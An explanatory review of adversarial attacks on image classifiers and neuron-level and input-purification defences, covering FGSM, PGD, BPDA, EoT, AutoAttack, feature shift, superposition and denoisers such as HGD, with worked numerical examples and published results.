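# Neuron-level defences against adversarial examples: inverting perturbations inside the network and the feature-shift problem

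## What is an adversarial perturbation, where can a defence act, and how is it tested?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The change is called an adversarial perturbation. Most of the work described here is on image recognition, where the altered picture usually looks the same to a person as the original. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to a picture. They did this by moving each pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

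Many defences clean the picture before the model classifies it, or train the model differently. Neuron-level defences use the network's hidden neurons, the internal units between the picture and the label. Some suppress or restore those neurons' outputs. Others use the outputs to compute a second change to the picture, meant to cancel the attacker's. *Fight Perturbations with Perturbations* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2021) introduced neuron-level inverse perturbation (NIP), which takes the second approach.

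### The attacker's problem

A classifier f takes an image x, which is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. Write y for the correct label, and L for a loss function, a number that grows as the scores fit y less well. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves:

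maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

The attack succeeds if the highest score for x + δ belongs to any class other than y. In a targeted attack, the attacker also picks which wrong class should get the highest score.

The budget ε limits the size of the perturbation, which depends on the norm ‖·‖ used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Most tests use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On the 0-to-255 scale used in image files, this lets the attacker change each of an image's 3,072 colour values by at most 8. A perturbation that uses this budget in full has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, while a common ℓ2 budget for the same images is 0.5.

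Real attackers need not respect any such limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call norm-bounded attacks a highly limited model of real threats, but defend using them because a model that fails against these small changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

### From one step to many

Such small changes matter because their effects can add up across many inputs. Suppose a neuron multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the products, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who raises every input with a positive weight by ε, and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, increases the sum by εmn. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the sum grows by about 0.96, although no input has moved by more than 0.032. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because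 its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies this idea to a whole network. The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss. Backpropagation, the procedure that also serves to train networks, then gives the gradient: for each colour value, how fast the loss changes as that value rises. The attacker keeps only the signs and moves every value by the full budget:

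x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

For a linear model, this single step is the best possible ℓ∞ attack, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave so linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this assumption of linearity. It found that images and their FGSM counterparts lay in different linear regions of the network, and that the network was less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This may help explain why one long step often misses perturbations that several short steps would find.

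Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the short steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the budget and repeat:

x_(t+1) = Proj(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x_t), y)))

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. For a colour value of 100 and a budget of 8, the range is 92 to 108. From a random start at 103, steps of 2 take the value to 105, 107 and then 109, which Proj moves back to 108. The other 3,071 values have also changed, so the next gradient may have the opposite sign and send this value back to 106. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 during training and twenty for their hardest test on CIFAR-10.

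### Inside a small network

The layers between the input and the final scores are the hidden layers. As an example, a grey image of 4 × 4 pixels has brightness 0.2 in its two left columns and 0.8 in its two right columns. The first hidden layer is convolutional: it slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. One filter covers 3 × 3 pixels and subtracts the mean of its left column from the mean of its right column. It fits into the image at four positions and gives 0.6 at each. These four numbers form a 2 × 2 grid called the filter's feature map. A second filter subtracts the mean of its top row from the mean of its bottom row and gives four zeros.

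The ReLU operation then replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The results are activations, the output values of hidden neurons for this image. Each feature map is one channel. Averaging a channel over its positions gives one number, here 0.6 for the first channel and 0 for the second. Chen and colleagues define a neuron's output as this average. The last layer turns the two averages into scores for two classes, "upright edge" and "level edge". If the scores equal the averages, the network predicts "upright edge".

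If an attacker brightens the left columns by 0.1 and darkens the right columns by 0.1, the first channel's activation drops from 0.6 to 0.4. The label stays the same because small changes to only sixteen pixels don't add up to much. This change in a hidden activation is called an attack-induced feature shift. It can occur in many more places in a practical network. Chen and colleagues count 50,782 neurons in the VGG19 network they use for CIFAR-10.

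### Where a defence can act

The simplest place for a defence to act is on the pixels. A defender can compress the image, reduce the number of colour levels, or have a generative model redraw it, and then pass the result to an unchanged classifier. The classifier without the defence is called the base model. This is a test-time defence because it acts when an image arrives and does not require retraining the base model.

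A second option is to change the hidden activations. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, sets randomly selected activations to zero and enlarges those that remain. Other methods add corrections to the activations. In the small network above, adding 0.2 to the first channel would undo the attack's effect exactly. But the defender sees only the perturbed image and has to infer from it that the activation should have been 0.6.

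Defenders can also change the weights through training. Adversarial training, the best-known approach, looks for weights θ that solve:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the same problem the attacker solves, so Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on each batch of training images and then updated the weights so that the network classified the perturbed images correctly. Networks trained against FGSM at large budgets overfitted to its narrow range of perturbations and showed no robustness to PGD. Small networks could fail to learn anything useful when the attack was strong. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same wide architecture after ordinary training.

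The last option is to change the pixels, using the hidden activations as a guide. In the small network, the defender would identify the first channel as important for the class "upright edge" and alter the pixels to raise its activation. NIP takes this approach. In a comparison of neuron-level methods by Chen and colleagues, it is the only one that modifies the input; the other methods aimed at adversarial examples modify activations or weights. A related method, AID-Purifier, also from 2021, uses a second network to estimate from the classifier's hidden activations whether the image contains a perturbation, then changes the pixels to lower that estimate.

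In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) divide test-time defences that adjust themselves to each input into input purification, which changes the image, and model adaptation, which changes parameters or activations. NIP counts as input purification under this division, even though it uses information from neurons. With the nine defences they examined, classification took between 2 and 518 times as long as with the base model alone.

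### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The norm and the budget define the capabilities. Tests of defences differ most in what the attacker knows, and this can make the same defence look excellent or worthless.

In a defence-unaware attack, the tester computes perturbations against the base model and then tests the defended model on the resulting images. Carlini and colleagues regard withstanding such an attack as a bare minimum that gives no evidence about further attacks. They reason from security practice, where defenders assume that the attacker knows how the system works and keep secret only what they can easily replace, such as keys. A defence may therefore draw fresh random numbers for each image, but it may not rely on its method staying secret.

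A transfer attack uses a substitute model, so a defence-unaware attack is a transfer attack with the base model as the substitute. Transfer works because images that fool one network often fool another, even one with a different architecture or training data. A standard attack package may distort the result by returning the original image whenever it fails to fool the substitute, which leaves many of the "attacked" images unperturbed. Croce and colleagues found that one defended model scored 60.9% when they transferred images in this way, and 52.2% when they transferred the perturbations that raised the loss as far as possible, even if these did not fool the substitute.

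Decision-based attacks need only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack, for example, starts with an image the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. This takes many queries, but because the attack uses no gradients or confidence scores, a defence has fewer ways to disrupt it by accident.

An adaptive attack is one designed against the whole defended system, after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, consider it a necessary part of any defence proposal. Such attacks are easy to carry out badly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they examined, although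 almost all of the original papers had already included some adaptive attack. They used existing techniques with a better choice of what to optimise. One objective they used repeatedly is to match the activations of hidden neurons rather than to push an image towards a wrong label. The attacker picks a natural image from another class and perturbs the original image until its activations at some inner layer match those of the natural image. A defence that inspects that layer then receives activations typical of a clean image from the wrong class.

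### Gradient masking and the tools against it

FGSM and PGD depend on useful gradients. A defence can make the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, so that the network appears more robust than it is. This is called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways a defence's design can cause it. The defence may contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may be random, so that a gradient computed on one run is unreliable on the next. Or it may run a long loop of computations for each image, which makes gradients vanish or explode. Neuron-level methods can do any of these. Keeping only the largest activations in a layer introduces jumps in its output, random pruning introduces noise, and optimising corrections to the activations introduces a loop.

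Something is wrong with the test if FGSM beats PGD, if a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, or if a larger budget does not help the attacker. With an unlimited budget, every attack should succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole image.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with steps that have no usable gradient. Suppose a defence g rounds the pixel values before the classifier f sees them. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value as it was, so the computed gradient is zero. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but on the way back pretends that g did nothing:

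∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

This is reasonable because g(x) stays close to x. More generally, any smooth function that resembles g can replace it in the backward pass. The substitution makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that also using the substitute in the forward pass made the attack much weaker or useless against some defences.

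Expectation over transformation (EoT) deals with randomness. The attacker runs the defence several times on the same image, with fresh random numbers each time, and averages the gradients:

(1/n) · [∇ₓ f_(r₁)(x) + … + ∇ₓ f_(rₙ)(x)]

The method was developed to make physical objects that fool image classifiers. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) designed the surface of a 3D-printed turtle by averaging over random viewpoints, lighting and printing errors. An image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in 2. An attack on a randomised defence averages over the random draws inside the network instead.

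AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it around APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. APGD starts with large steps. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or progress has otherwise stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. AutoAttack runs APGD with two different loss functions, along with FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

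AutoAttack uses a second loss function because cross-entropy can itself mask gradients. If a network gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, the computed gradient rounds to zero. A designer can cause this, even unintentionally, by multiplying all the scores by a large constant. The second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is unaffected by scale. For a correctly classified image, it equals minus the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest. Scores of 10, 5 and 2 give −5/8, and so do scores of 1,000, 500 and 200. Croce and Hein tested 49 non-random models, one of which had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under APGD with a targeted form of DLR. For all but one of the 49, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than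 ten percentage points.

Croce and colleagues point out that AutoAttack suits fixed models, but that a defence that runs an optimisation for each image can interfere with it. For such defences they combine APGD with BPDA and EoT, and adjust the combination case by case.

### Robust accuracy, defence success rate and upper bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Defence success rate, the main measure used by Chen and colleagues, is the share of successful adversarial examples that the defence returns to the correct class. Because their denominators differ, the two rates can differ widely, as a small invented example shows.

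In a hypothetical test on 1,000 images, an ordinary base model classifies 900 correctly, and an attack on this base model flips all 900. The defence restores 720, so its success rate is 80%, and accuracy on the attacked images is 72%. An adversarially trained base model also classifies 900 correctly, but the attack flips only 300 of them. The same defence restores 240. Its success rate is again 80%, but accuracy is 84% because 600 images never needed restoring. If the defence also spoils 60 of those 600, accuracy falls to 78%, but the success rate stays at 80% because it is measured only on images the attack flipped.

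The gap is more serious when the attacker adapts to the defence. Suppose that, in the first case, an attack on the whole defended system finds a working perturbation for 850 of the 900 images. Robust accuracy is then at most 5%, while the defence success rate computed on the old, fixed set of adversarial examples remains at 80%. That rate correctly describes how the defence treats those images, but it does not estimate robustness against someone who knows the defence.

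Accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. An image is robust only if no permitted perturbation changes its label, and an attack tries only some of them, so it can prove that an image is not robust but cannot prove that it is. Mądry and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255 and measured accuracies of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on a model from the same work and measured 44.04%.

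Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and such proofs exist for some networks. For example, a proof shows that one model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two figures. Without a proof, there is only the upper bound from the attack, which a better attack may lower.

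## What does a small change to the pixels do to the hidden neurons?

If h(x) is the list of activations that a hidden layer produces for image x, the attack-induced feature shift across the whole layer is:

Δh = h(x + δ) − h(x)

Each activation h_i responds to each colour value x_j at some rate, the partial derivative ∂h_i/∂x_j. The layer's Jacobian, J(x), is the table of all these rates, with one row per neuron and one column per colour value. When the attacker changes many values slightly, the effects add up:

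Δh_i ≈ J_i1 δ_1 + … + J_id δ_d, or for the whole layer, Δh ≈ J(x) δ

In a network built from linear layers and ReLUs, the Jacobian gives the exact shift in the hidden neurons until some neuron switches on or off. A neuron that is off has a row of zeros in the Jacobian, so it doesn't react until the perturbation pushes its input above zero. Some neurons switch under FGSM, which is why *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found the perturbed images in different linear regions. The Jacobian is therefore more accurate for the start of a shift than for its end point.

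### Small changes through two layers

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε raises neuron i the most by setting each δ_j to ε times the sign of J_ij. The shift is then ε times the sum of the absolute values in row i of J. For a linear neuron, the entries in this row are its weights. With 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the shift is 0.96, as in the earlier example.

Suppose the first layer has 100 such neurons, all switched on, whose weights have random signs. A neuron in the second layer multiplies each of their activations by +0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. By the chain rule, the second layer's Jacobian is the product of the two weight tables. Each colour value influences the second-layer neuron through all 100 first-layer neurons, each of which contributes +0.001 or −0.001. Most of these contributions cancel, leaving a net influence with an average size of about 0.008.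 The attacker can choose the sign of each colour change to match the sign of its net influence, so the largest possible shift is 3,072 × 8/255 × 0.008, or about 0.77. Random changes of the same size would typically shift the neuron by about 0.017.

This attack moves each first-layer neuron by 0.077 on average, about 8% of the shift the same budget could produce if the attacker targeted that neuron alone. The second-layer neuron moves a long way because 100 small shifts all push it in the same direction. A defender who searched the first layer for a few neurons with large shifts would find none.

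### How the shift looks at each layer

Trained networks show a similar build-up. In *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019), Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues measured it in VGG16, a common image classifier. They recorded the activations of 200 training images per class. For each test image, they found the training image with the closest activations at a given layer and checked whether the two images belonged to the same class.

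| Layer | Clean images | FGSM images | PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.53% | 69.19% | not given |
| 7 | 98.91% | 44.51% | 18.45% |
| 10 | 98.20% | 26.35% | 7.61% |
| 13 | 96.75% | 23.29% | 4.82% |

The fall from 69.19% to 23.29% appears to come from an FGSM attack on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, almost ten times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Asadi and colleagues do not name the attack where they first report the fall, but they repeat the figures for layers 7, 10 and 13 in a comparison of attacks, which identifies the attack and its budget. The undefended network's accuracy in that comparison, 19.94%, matches their result for MNIST.

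The test records which class the activations have moved towards, but not how far. Distances at layers 4 and 13 are not comparable anyway, because the layers differ in size and scale. Some of the trend is expected, because FGSM and PGD change the pixels to raise the loss at the output, which should affect the layers nearest the output most. The result still matters for any defence that compares activations with stored clean examples, because at layer 13 the closest example usually comes from the wrong class. Asadi and colleagues then repaired the activations by whitening and colouring, which adjusts the correlations between channels, and got better results when they chose the reference image by its pixels.

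### Are the classes too close together?

The Jacobian gives the size and direction of a shift, but it does not explain why such a small shift can change the label. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, attribute this to the short distances between classes in feature space. If no permitted perturbation can move an image's activations by more than λ, and the activations of images from different classes are always more than 2λ apart, then the regions that their perturbed versions can reach do not overlap, and a boundary can separate them.

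Their defence changes the network's weights through training. Each class y gets a centre c_y in feature space, which the network learns. For a training image with features f and class y, they add this term to the cross-entropy loss:

‖f − c_y‖ − average over other classes k of (‖f − c_k‖ + ‖c_y − c_k‖)

Reducing the term pulls an image towards its own class centre, pushes it away from the other centres and spreads the centres apart. Mustafa and colleagues applied it at three depths of a 110-layer network for CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.03 rose from 0.01% to 27.2%, and to 46.7% when they also used adversarial training. The deeper layers mattered most, as applying the term only at the earliest layer they tried left robust accuracy at 0.01%, while applying it only at the deepest gave 13.56%.

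They also looked for the usual signs of gradient masking and found none. PGD was stronger than FGSM, attacks with full access to the model were stronger than transfer attacks, and larger perturbation budgets did more damage. An attack on the combined loss, including the new term, lowered the best result by only about two percentage points.

AutoAttack removed almost all of this robustness. Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 0.28% at a budget of 8/255, against 44.04% for the adversarially trained model from Mądry and colleagues. They may have tested a different version of the defence, because they list its originally reported robust accuracy as 32.32%, not 46.7%, and their model's clean accuracy was 89.16%, whereas Mustafa and colleagues give 91.89% for their best model. But APGD with ordinary cross-entropy reduced the tested model's robust accuracy to 8.16%, so much of the apparent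 robustness probably came from a weak attack. Mustafa and colleagues had used ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, just enough to move a colour value from its original level to the edge of the permitted range. The gradient-free Square Attack left 33.91%, so a defence can apparently have almost no robustness and still pass the check for gradient masking that compares gradient-based attacks with gradient-free ones.

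The failure may be partly because the training term increases the distances between clean images but does not limit λ, the distance an attacker can move them. Multiplying all of a network's features and centres by ten puts the classes ten times as far apart, but it also makes every entry in the Jacobian, and therefore the shift, ten times as large. Once the term is negative, this rescaling lowers it further without making the network any more robust.

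AutoAttack is still the accepted test. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust models lose, takes its models from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if:

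average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst permitted δ for each image:

average of [ minimum over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose the first average is 0.5 and the attacker can shift the feature by 0.8 on every image. The second average is then −0.3, so the feature points to the wrong class under attack. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will learn such a fragile feature alongside robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations of a deep network's last hidden layer as its features.

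To test the idea, they added small perturbations to training images so that an ordinary network assigned each one to a chosen wrong class. They then labelled the images with those wrong classes and trained a new network on them. The whole training set looked mislabelled to a person, but the new network still classified unperturbed test images well, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help to predict the classes.

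In another experiment, the researchers started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until its last-layer activations in an adversarially trained network matched those of a training image. They then gave the altered image the training image's label. A network trained in the ordinary way on these altered images had some robustness. When the researchers made the images with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them had good accuracy on clean images but almost no robustness.

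Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. At 8/255, ordinary training on the altered images gave 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They conclude that the altered images still contain fragile features.

They also argue that some adversarial examples, which they call adversarial bugs, don't use predictive features but exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights. To tell the two kinds apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. If a perturbation also changes the copies' outputs substantially, it has probably changed a pattern in the data that all of the networks use. If the copies' outputs hardly change, it is probably a bug. Bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks at small budgets, while most attacks at larger budgets used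 predictive features. This is compatible with the original argument, since Ilyas and colleagues had noted that adversarial examples might have other causes too.

### Features that share neurons

Networks may represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Here a feature is a property of the input, such as "has wheels", that the network represents as a direction in activation space. With more features than neurons, these directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature partly activates or suppresses others.

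For example, two neurons without a ReLU of their own can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An image containing only the first feature, at strength 1, produces the activations (1, 0). To read a feature's strength, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and adds the results. This gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others, and a ReLU then sets the negative values to zero.

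An attacker now adds the other two features at strength 0.6 each. The activations become (0.4, 0). The first feature now reads 0.4, although the attacker did not change it. The two added features read −0.2 each, and the ReLU hides them again. In general, with feature strengths a_i and directions v_i of length 1:

reading of feature j = a_j + sum over i ≠ j of a_i (v_j · v_i)

The sum is the interference, and it usually stays small because only a few features are active in any one image, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). But an attacker can activate many features at once, in combinations that natural images never contain.

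Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability. They trained small models to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The models stored more features when each one appeared less often, so changing how often features appeared controlled the amount of superposition. More superposition made the models more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the features lay in pairs pointing in opposite directions. With features equally rare, adversarially trained models stored fewer of them per hidden unit.

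Gorton and Lewis then studied ResNet18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained at different budgets on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The true features of these networks are unknown, so they used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. For a given number of entries, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. PGD raised the average number of active entries in the network's last stage from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128.

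In the small models, superposition and robustness each affect the other. The ResNet18 results are weaker. They link adversarial training to an indirect measure of superposition, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they couldn't change superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to hold its features without interference. In their tests, adversarial training increased this number while making the network more robust on simple tasks with large networks, but reduced it on harder tasks or with smaller networks. Adversarial training therefore can't work only by reducing superposition.

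The clearest evidence for the mechanism comes from *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025). They studied a linear network that compresses the input with a weight table W and then computes a score for each class k from a direction w_k. The feature shift is exactly Wδ. For a given ℓ2 budget, the perturbation that does most to raise class k over class j is therefore:

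δ proportional to Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The perturbations PGD found matched this prediction with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the hidden layer had as many units as there were classes, no class interfered with another, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

Stevinson and colleagues also tested vision transformers, a widely used type of image classifier. They used the overlaps between class directions in the last layer to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.89 when they squeezed the ten classes into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. Interference from these overlaps is enough to cause adversarial examples, but it may explain much less in a network with enough dimensions for its classes. The tests cover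 only the last layer, where the class directions are known.

Fragile features and superposition may be connected. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave small models 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer to pack into the hidden units. But the set-up made this outcome likely, because the attacker could completely overwrite any weak feature. No weak feature exceeded 0.2, while the attack could change the input by up to 10% of the average input length, which is about 1 or more.

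### Can changing single neurons undo the shift?

Returning every neuron in a layer to its clean activation would undo the shift completely, even if features share neurons. In a network without shortcuts around that layer, all later layers would then return to their clean activations too. But the defender does not know the clean activations.

Changing a single neuron usually does much less. In the two-layer example, returning one of the 100 first-layer neurons to its clean value removes less than 0.01 of the 0.77 shift in the second layer. The defender could instead cancel the 0.77 exactly by moving that neuron by 7.7, a hundred times its own shift. But the other 99 neurons would still have shifted values, and any other second-layer neuron that takes input from the altered one with a weight of 0.1 would move by another 0.77, a new error known as a defence-induced feature shift.

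Such a correction could still restore the label, since the label depends only on which class has the highest score. A defence can therefore have a high success rate even if most of the hidden features remain wrong.

Superposition also makes some activations ambiguous. In the three-feature example, adding 0.6 to the first neuron is enough to turn (0.4, 0) back into (1, 0). But an unattacked image whose first feature has strength 0.4 also produces (0.4, 0), and the same correction would distort it. The defender cannot tell the two images apart from this layer alone. Correcting whole feature directions instead of single neurons would avoid some side effects, but the defender would first have to find those directions, and still could not resolve this ambiguity.

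If the classes lie close together, a repair can be small, but the defender has to know which class to move the activations towards. If the problem is instead fragile features, the perturbed image contains real evidence for the wrong class, so its activations may look normal. Suppressing the neurons that respond to this evidence also removes information that helps with clean images.

Adversarial bugs are much easier to undo. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes to perturbed images. Only 4.5% of the ordinary PGD examples returned to the correct label, compared with 85.7% of the examples designed to fool one network but not its retrained copies. Bugs are most common at small perturbation budgets, so a repair method tested only against weak attacks may look far better than it is.

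## Why does cleaning the input often leave the hidden features wrong?

A defender who does not know the clean activations can try to recover the clean image instead, and let the unchanged classifier recompute them. If g is the cleaning step, the error that remains in a hidden layer has two parts:

h(g(x + δ)) − h(x) = [h(g(x + δ)) − h(g(x))] + [h(g(x)) − h(x)]

The first bracket is the attack residue, the difference the perturbation still makes after cleaning. The second is the defence-induced feature shift, which occurs even when the image hasn't been attacked. Stronger cleaning tends to shrink the residue but enlarge the shift.

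### How the cleaning methods work

JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, most coarsely for the finest ones. This rounding may remove a perturbation made of fine detail.

Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. With eight levels, neighbouring levels are about 36 apart on the 0-to-255 scale. Most changes of 8 or less disappear, but one that pushes a value past the midpoint between two levels becomes a change of about 36. Spatial smoothing replaces each pixel with an average or median of its neighbourhood.

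Total variance minimisation, from *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), keeps a random selection of pixels and looks for a simple image z that agrees with them:

minimise over z: mismatch on the selected pixels + λ · (sum of differences between neighbouring pixels)

A larger λ gives a smoother image. Super-resolution uses a network trained on natural images to enlarge the picture and fill in plausible detail. Sparse coding rebuilds the image from a few patterns in a learned dictionary, in the hope that representing the perturbation would take many more. Diffusion purification adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a generative model to remove the noise step by step.

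### Less pixel error, the same feature error

The 4 × 4 image from the earlier example has brightness 0.2 in its two left columns and 0.8 in its two right columns, and its upright-edge channel has an activation of 0.6. Suppose an attacker raises the left columns by 0.15 in rows 1 and 3, lowers them by 0.05 in rows 2 and 4, and makes the opposite changes in the right columns. The average pixel error is 0.1, and the activation falls to 0.5.

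The defender now replaces every pixel with the average of its column. The clean image has uniform columns, so this step would not change it, and there is no defence-induced shift. In the attacked image, the step removes the stripes and leaves 0.25 on the left and 0.75 on the right. This halves the average pixel error to 0.05, but the activation is still 0.5 because the stripes had already cancelled out in the channel's average. All of the feature error came from the uniform part of the perturbation, which averaging down a column cannot remove.

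Bit-depth reduction can fail in the opposite way. The earlier attack on this image brightened the left columns by 0.1 and darkened the right columns by 0.1, which lowered the activation to 0.4. If the defender rounds every pixel to the nearest of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the attacked and clean images both become 1/3 on the left and 2/3 on the right. This removes the attack completely, but the activation is now 0.33, which is further from the clean value of 0.6 than the attacked value of 0.4 was.

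### The denoiser that learned from hidden features

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, found the same mismatch in a full-size network. They trained two denoisers to clean ImageNet photographs for Inception v3, a standard classifier. Both learned to minimise the pixel error ‖x − x̂‖, the sum of absolute differences between the clean image x and the denoised image x̂. One was an autoencoder, which squeezes the image through a narrow middle layer and loses detail. The other was a U-Net, which has extra connections that carry detail past the narrow layer. It estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the image.

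| Denoiser | Pixel error at 4/255 | Accuracy at 4/255 | Pixel error at 16/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0177 | 14.5% | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0359 | 51.4% | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| U-Net | 0.0140 | 20.0% | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

At the larger budget, the U-Net removed more than 60% of the pixel error, but accuracy fell slightly. The autoencoder more than tripled the accuracy at the smaller budget, even though it doubled the pixel error.

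To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured the relative error at each layer l of the classifier:

E_l = ‖f_l(x_p) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

Here f_l gives the activations at layer l, and x_p is the attacked or denoised version of x. Dividing by the size of the clean activations makes layers of different scales easier to compare. Averaged over 30 images attacked at 16/255, the error for the U-Net's denoised images started well below the error for the attacked images, but it grew from layer to layer and the two were close at the top layer. Images with Gaussian noise had a much smaller error at the top layer.

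Their high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) keeps the U-Net and replaces the pixel loss with a loss on the classifier's activations:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖

During training, the gradient passes back through the frozen classifier into the denoiser. Layer l is the last convolutional layer in one version and the final scores in another. The method needs pairs of clean and attacked images but no labels, and Liao and colleagues made 210,000 attacked images from 30,000 photographs. Once trained, HGD changes only the pixels of an incoming image and no longer uses the hidden activations.

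The version trained on the final scores reached 75.2% accuracy at 4/255 and 69.2% at 16/255. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 76.7% without a defence to 76.2%. The pixel-trained U-Net had the same architecture but reached only 13.8% at 16/255, which is good evidence that the choice of loss matters. The denoiser also worked in front of a ResNet classifier that was not used in its training, reaching 71.7% at 16/255, almost as high as the 72.9% for a denoiser trained with that ResNet.

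Images denoised by HGD contained more pixel noise than the attacked images. HGD's estimate of the perturbation correlated strongly with the real one but was too large, whereas the pixel-trained U-Net's estimate was too small. Liao and colleagues conclude that HGD removes part of the attack and adds a helpful perturbation. An entry based on HGD won the defence track of a 2017 competition against 106 other teams.

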